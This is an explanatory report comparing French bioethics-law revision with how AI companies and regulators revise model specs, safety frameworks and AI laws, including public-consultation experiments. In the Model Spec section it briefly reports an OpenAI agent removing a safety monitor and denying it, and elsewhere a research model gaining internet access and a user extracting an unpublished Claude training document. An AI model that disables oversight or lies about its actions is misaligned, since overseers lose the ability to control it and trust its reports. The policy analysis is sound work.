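The CCNE published Opinion 153, on bioethics for future generations, in December 2026. Its two main directions are to keep questioning the ethics of scientific progress, including who has access to new treatments, and to begin discussing what makes people healthy or ill, such as climate, pollution, food, digital tools and lack of money. The committee thinks France has so far invested little in prevention, and it wants the next law to take these risks into account.

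Most early coverage concentrated on surrogacy. *Une GPA « altruiste » évoquée par le CCNE* (de Pompignan, 2026), an article on the conservative website Boulevard Voltaire, reports that the committee restated its opposition to commercial surrogacy but that some members raised the possibility of an altruistic form. According to *Le CCNE envisage une GPA altruiste dans de rares situations médicales* (Yaktu, 2026), a digest of French press reports produced with AI, the committee is considering a possible exception for rare medical cases, notably women without a womb. The surrogate would be unpaid and might be a relative, and strict conditions would apply. The 45 members are divided on the idea, so it is not a united recommendation to legalise surrogacy.

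Even a divided opinion is a notable change from 2018, when the committee simply opposed surrogacy. It also gives Bazin a new example, because the CCNE had reported in July that most participants in the 2026 consultation did not seem to want legal surrogacy, and five months later its own opinion treated an exception as conceivable. The two positions are compatible if participants were thinking of paid surrogacy rather than a woman carrying a child for her sister. The committee also has a duty to reason for itself. Still, anyone who attended a debate to defend the ban could reasonably ask what effect attending had.

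According to Yaktu, the opinion also covers assisted reproduction after a partner's death, egg donation within female couples and some uses of genetic tests. The CCNE had supported a version of assisted reproduction after a partner's death in 2018 without success, and Delfraissy had declined to answer deputies' questions about egg donation within female couples in June 2026. Critics responded within hours. Gènéthique's *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026) called the committee's thinking incomplete and its recommendations out of step with its duty to take a long view. The government that takes office after the presidential election of spring 2027 will probably decide which recommendations to put in a bill.

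## How do AI companies revise the rules for their models?

AI companies revise these rules whenever they choose, and no outside body has to approve the changes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced five updates to its rules, the Model Spec, between September 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic kept its first constitution for 32 months and then replaced the whole text. Neither company has published a date for its next revision. More developers now issue such documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues found little independent guidance on writing them in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), so each company has largely had to invent its own procedure.

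### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. Users, and the developers who build products on the model, can switch off a user-level rule, but only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline. In an example from the *Model Spec* (2025), someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI can therefore revise a rule by changing its wording, its level of authority or both.

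The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from May 2024, and OpenAI rewrote it in February 2025. The table lists the updates OpenAI has announced since then. The latest is from *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and the others are from *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Main changes | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | A new top level of authority, "root"; rules for agents, meaning models that take actions as well as chat | Models were taking on more work as agents |
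| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm section extended to delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people | Supporting users' well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries and real-world support |
| 18 August 2026 | More on teenagers' relationships with chatbots; new section on the limits of a model's abilities; some old guidance removed | Clarity; the old guidance was out of date |
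| 29 October 2026 | Whole document reorganised around five values; most style rules dropped | More capable models need good judgement where their instructions run out |

OpenAI treats being faithful to what people intend as the foundational value of the five. The other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and caring for those affected.

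Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI does not name the approvers there or explain what happens when they disagree, though it reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. The company usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models do.

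Most updates to OpenAI's rules for its models are prompted by public feedback, problems that staff find, changes in the company's other policies, or new products or abilities. Because these updates respond to events rather than follow a schedule, a rule that attracts no complaints and affects no new product could stay in place for years without anyone asking whether it is still right. A review clause exists to prevent this.

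OpenAI publishes a finished version of its rules and then invites criticism. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with the October 2026 rewrite, the company asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. OpenAI has also asked participants to rank model answers and turned their rankings into proposed changes. But it has no duty to consult before a revision or to answer the comments it receives.

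OpenAI's record of changes to its Model Spec is fairly good. In February 2025 the company put the Spec in a public online repository and announced that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. Readers can compare versions line by line, and a changelog lists the main differences. The reasons for changes are harder to find. For example, since September 2025 the Spec had included a rule that agents should limit the side effects of their actions, for instance by preferring steps that a person can reverse. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered this rule from root level to user level, and the changelog records the change in one line.

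In its release note (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*), OpenAI wrote only that it had revised its guidance on side effects. It did not mention that users could now waive the rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. A short public explanation would have helped people judge a revision that loosened one protection and tightened another. They had reason to care, because OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

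### How one rule changed

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI extended the self-harm section of its rules for models. It changed the heading from "Do not encourage self-harm" to "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" and added examples in which the model acknowledges a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. Before the change, the model had only general rules about honesty and flattery to guide its reply to a user who writes that the neighbours are sending threats through the television. It should now take the user's fear seriously without agreeing that the threats are real.

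OpenAI said it wanted to strengthen its guidance on well-being. It was also under pressure because the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide had sued it that August over his conversations with ChatGPT.

On 3 October, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 with new training on signs of distress, more than three weeks before it published the new wording of the rule. On 27 October it reported that the retrained model behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the standard, and it chose hard cases, so these figures do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Such a large improvement is still good evidence that the training worked, but not that the published wording caused the improvement, because the wording came later.

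The same update added a section on users' ties to the rest of the world, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model. The section is at root level, so users cannot switch it off. A lonely person who values a chatbot's affection might reasonably object, while a worried parent might want a stricter rule. More research on loneliness would help, but it could not settle how much dependence an adult is entitled to choose.

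Other changes reach customers unevenly. Under the October 2026 Spec, the model should not guess which opinion a user wants to hear and then supply it. The day OpenAI published the Spec, it also released an update to make GPT-6 less flattering, but only for people on its free and cheapest plans and as a fallback for other subscribers. The main GPT-6 model on the two higher plans, Plus and Pro, did not change. OpenAI did not present the update as carrying out the new Spec, but it conceded, as it had a year earlier, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

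### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's first constitution, published in May 2023, was a list of principles for choosing between two possible answers. Some were adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was to prefer the answer that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anthropic replaced the list on 21 January 2026 because Claude had struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026).

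Claude's new constitution is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic explains the reasons behind its rules at length because it hopes a model that has learned those reasons will handle cases nobody foresaw. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes this as teaching the chatbot how to think and not just what to do.

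OpenAI writes its rules mainly for people. It argues that explicit rules give the public something to debate, whereas an instruction such as "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to decide which requests to refuse. Explicit rules are also easier to revise. A citizen panel could discuss whether a particular rule should be at root or user level, but amending a long description of good character would be much harder, and checking whether a model had changed in response would be harder still. OpenAI has moved partway towards Anthropic's approach by reorganising its document around values, although Mowshowitz thinks the document still consists of rules of action and that the contrast between the two approaches has, if anything, widened.

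Anthropic decides what goes into its constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. Outside experts could therefore influence the text, but Anthropic chose them. Joe Carlsmith, an employee who helped write the constitution, spoke about drafting such documents at Yale Law School two months after its publication (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

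Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document", according to Storyboard18, a marketing news site. In the January 2026 text, the company wrote that it intended to revise the document as its understanding improved and that parts might come to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Most legislatures are less frank about the possible flaws in a new law. However, Anthropic's statement doesn't set a date for a revision or give anyone outside the company the right to start one.

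Publication can also lag behind training. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an unpublished text about its character and values. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the company had trained the model on such a document. For some time, the published version was still the 2023 list, while Anthropic trained its newest model on something else. The current constitution has a different gap, because it covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

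*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves, though its behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, chiefly in the system cards it publishes with new models.

Microsoft has come closest to consulting the way a government does. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct that will guide the development of its AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It asked for feedback on the draft, so people can object before the rules apply (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Whether Microsoft changes anything in response won't be clear until it publishes the final version.

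### Safety frameworks

Companies set the conditions for training and releasing dangerous models in separate documents called safety frameworks. A typical framework names an ability that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before deploying a model with that ability.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracked under it. The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise much. Google DeepMind revised its own framework in February and September 2025, and the second revision added a category for harmful manipulation, a risk closely related to persuasion. Reasonable experts could defend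 either company's decision, but nobody was responsible for comparing the two.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework commits the company to reviewing it at least once a year. But both later changes to its safety rules followed incidents or pauses. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

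According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. Staff must also complete one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI put these rules in place about three months after the first pause, whereas France took two years just to pass its last bioethics bill.

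Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how quick revision can also weaken a commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next model to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later. The old standard may have been unrealistic, but changing a rule just before it would apply invites suspicion, even when the change is sensible.

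Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The third version of its policy no longer promised to do this regardless of what competitors did. It did promise regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has force, since one company cannot stop the others by stopping itself. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the original promise, and people who had trusted the company because of that promise had no vote on removing it.

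### A rule for users

Companies write rules for their customers too. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to take effect on 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research, as Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. Anthropic enforces the ban by letting Claude end the conversation. It first gave two models this ability in August 2025 and has not published how often they use it.

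The ban depends on a moral judgement about whether mistreating an AI model can matter for the model's own sake. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about this. Pope Leo XIV and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious, according to Goa. Someone who agrees with them could still support the ban, perhaps because cruelty is a bad habit to practise. Anthropic did not ask the public before choosing the rule.

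Anthropic had already fixed the wording and the date when it gave customers five weeks' notice, so the notice gave them time to adjust but was not a consultation. The lack of consultation probably did little harm here because the ban restricts so few people. But the same policy update also tightened the rules on weapons software, surveillance, election targeting and AI-controlled hardware, where customers and other affected people have far more at stake.

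### How the record compares with France

| | French bioethics laws | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between revisions | Seven to ten years | Six weeks to eight months since September 2025 | 32 months |
| Next review due | By 2 August 2028 | No date | No date |
| Who decides | Parliament | OpenAI staff | Anthropic |
| Consultation before a change | Required for government bills | Optional | Optional, with people Anthropic chooses |
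| Public record | Bills, debates, amendments and votes | Past versions, changelog and release notes | The text, with reasons for its rules, and an announcement |
| Evaluation | OPECST, a parliamentary office | OpenAI's own published tests | Anthropic's own system cards |

AI companies revise their rules much faster than France revises its bioethics laws, which has practical value. In August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance written for models that could not yet reason through a problem before answering. Some earlier models had needed an instruction to show their working before answering a hard calculation, while newer ones learn to do this in training. French surgeons still have to complete a chain of kidney exchanges within 24 hours, years after the limit became an obstacle. Within an afternoon, a company could also have corrected a rule like France's deadline for storing embryos.

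OpenAI's case for flexible revision rests partly on its staff's knowledge of where rules fail in real use and which behaviour training can produce. OpenAI argues that no one person can keep track of the whole system, so it needs reviewers from many fields. It also argues that publishing the rules limits its own freedom, because it has to make any change openly. This last argument is only partly convincing, because OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that the public version may not include every detail. It described that version as fully consistent with how it wants its models to behave, but outsiders cannot verify this.

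Critics can also point to the companies' interests. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. It also promised to design answers to benefit the user, rather than to increase revenue or keep people online for longer than is good for them. That promise is valuable, but OpenAI can delete it and might profit from breaking it. A French government with a majority can also repeal a protection, but only after a public debate in which its opponents can speak.

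Whoever revises the rules also decides which changes count as important. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays OpenAI's description of its October rewrite, including the removal of most of its "detailed style guidance". Mowshowitz found that the removed material included sections on loving humanity and being curious, and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI may have thought that the value of care already covered it. In the French Parliament, a deputy who disagreed could have tabled an amendment to restore the section, and the minister would have had to oppose it in public.

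France does less well on outside evaluation than the formal comparison suggests, because OPECST is part of Parliament and reported late. OpenAI tests its models against the Spec and has released the test scenarios, so outsiders can examine its methods. Its chart shows newer models complying better, but the company judged older models by the current rules too, so a 2024 model can lose marks for breaking a rule OpenAI wrote in 2025. OpenAI believes this effect is small and most of the improvement is real. Like OPECST, it evaluates its own work, but it also chooses when to do so and what to measure.

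The public has less power over AI companies' rules than over France's bioethics laws. French consultations do not bind Parliament, but citizens can vote against deputies who ignore them. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can complain or switch to another company, which puts pressure on OpenAI in a competitive market. But switching does not help an employee whose firm has chosen the software, or a job applicant whose letter a model reads. Mowshowitz published a comparison of OpenAI's old and new Model Specs five days after the new one appeared, and OpenAI was free to ignore it.

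## What review dates do AI laws already contain?

The EU, three American states and South Korea have written recurring reviews or plans into their AI laws. The EU reviews parts of its own legislation, while the American laws mostly require companies to review their safety frameworks. None of these laws guarantees ordinary citizens a role comparable to the one they have in the French États généraux.

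### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, policing and border control. Companies may sell systems for these uses if the systems meet requirements such as effective human oversight.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, must assess both lists once a year. Under *Article 112*, it reports its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote.

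The Commission reviews larger questions less often. By 2 August 2028, which is also the French Parliament's deadline, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, whether the Act's transparency duties should cover more systems, and whether supervision works. It must repeat that review every four years. Its first report on the whole Act, which must consider whether the EU needs a special agency for AI, is due by 2 August 2029, with further reports every four years.

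Article 112 specifies who reviews what and who receives the report more precisely than the French clause does. But the Commission has to propose amendments only "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. Parliament and the Council normally cannot amend an EU law without a Commission proposal, so a review that ends without one usually does not lead to an amendment.

In all these reviews, the Commission must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council, the AI Board (which represents the member states) and "other relevant bodies or sources". The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act, must also develop a "participative" method for reviewing the lists, but the article does not specify who should participate.

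### The first yearly review

The Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025. It later told a member of the European Parliament that it would finish in April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It sent the report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. OPECST's evaluation of the French bioethics law, also due in August 2025, came even later.

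The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on three kinds of evidence. The first is a consultation of member states that the AI Office held in May and June 2025. Most participating states saw no reason to change the bans, and many said the same about the high-risk list. They had almost no experience of either, because the bans had applied only since February 2025, national authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk rules did not apply yet.

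The second was an open consultation in the summer of 2025, which drew 547 responses. Of these, 409 came from organisations, including 150 companies, 93 associations, 56 civil society groups and five consumer organisations. Most of the 138 individuals described themselves as independent experts, academics or providers of AI systems. Only 14 chose "other", the category that best fits an ordinary citizen. They accounted for under 3% of all responses.

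The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question about the bans as satisfied with them. The consultation dealt mainly with how to apply the high-risk rules, so many people may have skipped it because they had no opinion on the bans. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans, and about 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. Some organisations therefore wanted more protection, but the Commission's remark that "a significant number" found the bans sufficient gives Parliament very little information.

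The third source was a database of AI incidents that the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, compiled mostly from news reports. It contained 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and the Commission examined about 30% of the incidents in more detail. It found that no ban covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Article 5 bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities to change their behaviour, whereas these systems harm people by depicting them.

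The Commission reached this useful finding before anyone had enforced the Act, so an early review can apparently reveal a new harm even when it is too soon to judge how the existing rules work. But the most recent incidents were a year old when the report appeared. The next yearly assessment is due in 2026.

### Quick changes and slow ones

The Commission can change the high-risk list itself, but not the bans. For example, Annex III covers certain AI systems used in life and health insurance, and several respondents wanted it to cover car and home insurance too. The Commission could add these with a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. It would have to show that the new uses are at least as risky as those already on the list. The change would then take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months, or six if either asked for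 more time.

A new ban requires an amendment to the Act, which the Commission must propose and Parliament and the Council must both adopt. Some respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act treats it as high-risk. In its report, the Commission found too little evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people and left the question for a later review.

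France similarly lets ministers add a disease to the newborn screening list but requires a statute for practices that intrude on the body. The distinction is sensible, but some questions fit neither route well. One government and many respondents raised concerns about AI companions and chatbots that offer emotional support. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots do not match any use in Annex III. The Commission can add uses only within the annex's eight existing areas, so if companions fall outside all of them, the legislature would have to create a ninth. The areas are not due for review until August 2028, and until then the Commission plans to monitor these chatbots and collect evidence. OpenAI had added a section on emotional dependence to its own rules by October 2025.

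The European Commission also states that public concern alone is not enough to add a use to the high-risk list. The use must pose a demonstrable risk comparable to those of uses already listed. This protects companies from rules based on brief public alarm, but it leaves little room for changes in what people find acceptable, which led to several of the French revisions.

The power to amend Annex III lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. The yearly reviews are required only while this power lasts.

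### The reform of 2026

The EU reopened the Act well before the general review of 2029. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, when most of the Act did not yet apply. Parliament approved an amended version the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The process took just over eight months, compared with two years for the last French bioethics bill.

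The reform's main purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk AI. It moved their start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. They published one standard for high-risk systems that month, and the rest were still in development.

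The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left every date in article 112 unchanged. The Commission was going to review the areas in Annex III after two years' experience of those rules. It will now have eight months' experience, and the rules for regulated products will start to apply on the day its report is due. Governments could reasonably answer again that it is too early to judge. A legislature that postpones a rule should probably postpone its review too, or at least plan a second review soon afterwards.

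The reform also changed the substance of the Act. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Parliament and the Council also added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company that sells a general image generator can also break these bans if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not installed reasonable safeguards.

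The new bans closed the gap that the Commission had found in its yearly review, but the review did not prompt them. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that lawmakers and governments were already pushing to add a ban during the talks on the Omnibus. The Commission delivered its report in May, less than four weeks before Parliament voted. If the Commission had met its August 2025 deadline, it might have included the ban in its own proposal that November.

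Several official bodies gave opinions on the Omnibus, including the EU's data protection authorities and the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other organised groups. The regulation's preamble also lists consultations with stakeholders, but none with citizens chosen to reflect the population.

### Yearly reviews in three American states

American state laws place most of the duty to review on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate. A company that makes a material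 change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The justification that SB 53 requires is an improvement on voluntary practice. OpenAI, for instance, recorded a change to its rule on side effects in a single line of a changelog. But SB 53 does not require a company to consult anyone before making a change, and a company could withdraw an important promise as long as it explained why within a month. A company that releases a new model must give people a way to contact it, but it does not have to reply.

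These duties also cover only part of a company's AI value rules, because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that evades human control. SB 53 does not require a yearly review of a model specification, so it lets a company rewrite its chatbot's rules on flattery or emotional dependence without publishing a justification.

California must review part of SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider recent developments and recommend whether to update certain definitions, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. One is the definition of a frontier model, which depends on the computing power used in training and could become outdated as training methods improve. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by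 rule, but under the final law only the Legislature can. Legislation is a slower way to update these fairly technical definitions.

New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers adopted California's revenue threshold, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Because New York's law is now similar to California's, a large developer can probably use one yearly review of its framework for both states.

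New York, by contrast, has given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could add detail without waiting for the legislature. New York agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and accept public comments on them, but the commenters would be self-selected, as they were on the French consultation website in 2018.

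Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law requires large developers to update their frameworks every year (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*) and to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Skadden expects developers to use the interval to build compliance programmes (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

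Outside audits are useful because AI companies have largely evaluated themselves. An auditor can check whether a company ran a safety test it had promised, but a compliance audit won't determine whether the promise was strict enough or whether the public would accept the remaining risk. France puts those questions to its citizens and Parliament.

### How the clauses compare

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years. The minister first hears from other ministries and local governments, and a national AI committee must approve the plan. This keeps policy up to date, but it does not require anyone to re-examine the Act itself, so an outdated legal duty could stay in place even if each new plan is published on time.

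| Law | Subject of the review | Timing | Who reviews, and whom they must hear | Assured part for ordinary citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bioethics law, article 41 | The whole law | By 2 August 2028 | Parliament, after an evaluation by OPECST | Yes, before a government bill: public debates and a citizen panel |
| EU AI Act, article 112(1) | Lists of bans and high-risk uses | Every year | The Commission, taking account of the AI Board, Parliament and Council | None |
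| EU AI Act, article 112(2) | High-risk areas, transparency duties and supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | As above | None |
| EU AI Act, article 112(3) | The whole Act | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | As above | None |
| California, SB 53: frameworks | Each large developer's safety framework | At least once a year | The developer, with no duty to consult | None |
| California, SB 53: definitions | Key definitions in the law | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | The Department of Technology, which advises the Legislature | None |
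| New York, RAISE Act | Each large developer's safety framework | Similar to California, from January 2027 | The developer | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Each large developer's framework and compliance | Every year from 2028 | The developer and an independent auditor | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | National AI plan, not the Act itself | Every three years | The science minister, after hearing ministries and local governments | None |

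Several of the AI clauses are stronger than the French one in other respects. They require more frequent reviews of narrower questions, and Illinois requires an outside check that no French body provides. Ordinary Europeans can answer a Commission consultation, and Californians can write to a developer or a state legislator, but these clauses don't require anyone to seek out people who would not otherwise take part.

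### Do review dates invite lobbying?

One objection to fixed review dates is that companies know in advance when to lobby. Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues found that interest groups mobilise as a rule's expiry date approaches. The first AI Act consultation drew 150 responses from companies and five from consumer organisations, which suggests that companies have more resources to take part. Companies may also delay spending on compliance if they expect a review to soften the rule.

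The opposite argument is that companies lobby anyway, and a schedule at least limits when they can hope to succeed. A minister can tell them to wait for the review, and a consumer group with one AI specialist can prepare more easily for a known date than for a surprise bill. Some lobbying is for new laws rather than weaker ones. Illinois lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Companies presumably prefer similar rules in every state to fifty different ones.

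The evidence so far gives only limited support to either side. Both major reopenings, in New York and the EU, happened outside any review schedule, so review dates did not cause them. But the EU's review dates did not prevent early changes either, since the legislature amended the Act three years before its first general review was due.

The date when the high-risk rules were due to apply seems to have mattered more than the review dates. If Parliament and the Council had not agreed on the Omnibus by 2 August 2026, companies would have had to obey those rules without the standards they needed. Talks had stalled over the list of regulated products, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* described pressure to adopt the text as soon as possible. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the deadline. By contrast, the Commission had missed the date for its yearly review by nine months, and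 no company had to do anything differently as a result.

The scope of a review may also affect lobbying more than its date does. In its yearly review, the Commission could consider only two lists, under criteria fixed in advance. Most respondents did not ask it to remove anything from either list, and it proposed no deletions. The Omnibus made 43 numbered amendments to the Act, which gave companies many more provisions to bargain over. But its wider scope also helped people who wanted stricter rules, because they could attach the ban on intimate images to a bill that industry urgently needed.

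The EU has since given organised commercial and non-commercial interests a more regular channel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected a co-chair to represent each group in November 2026. The commercial co-chair works for a Portuguese AI company and the other for a digital rights organisation. This may make lobbying more balanced, though both co-chairs come from organisations that already follow AI policy closely.

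## What happened when the public was asked about AI rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. In both cases the answers overlapped substantially with what the company had already written, and the company kept the final decision. In France, about 2,150 people attended regional meetings on AI in health during the États généraux of 2026. They agreed that humans should stay in control, but they rarely agreed on anything precise enough to become a rule.

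### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a language model on principles collected from the public. They believed the model was the first of its kind. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because trials without it had produced many unusable answers. It also removed people with little interest in AI, so the sample was probably less representative than its quotas suggest.

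Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution at the time. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a model could not carry out. They rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity. A chatbot in 2023 could not report anyone, but an agent with email access can, so moderators would find it harder to reject that statement today.

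The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. One with 95% and 20% scores only 0.19, even if the first group is much larger.

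*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the measure can exclude a statement that most participants support. But it protects only groups that show up in the voting pattern, so a religious minority spread evenly across both groups would get no special protection.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements, down to a score of 0.723, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. Matching the lengths made the later comparison fairer, but it also meant the public's constitution could not be longer than the company's. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

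About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for disabled people. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large difference on disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution had a barely statistically significant lead, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

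Some of the two models' answers differed noticeably. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political opinion surveys, though, the public model refused more often, perhaps because its principles stressed impartiality. Its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. A model trained on the public's rules can resemble the public's opinions less, which is reasonable if people want a chatbot to be neutral rather than share their politics.

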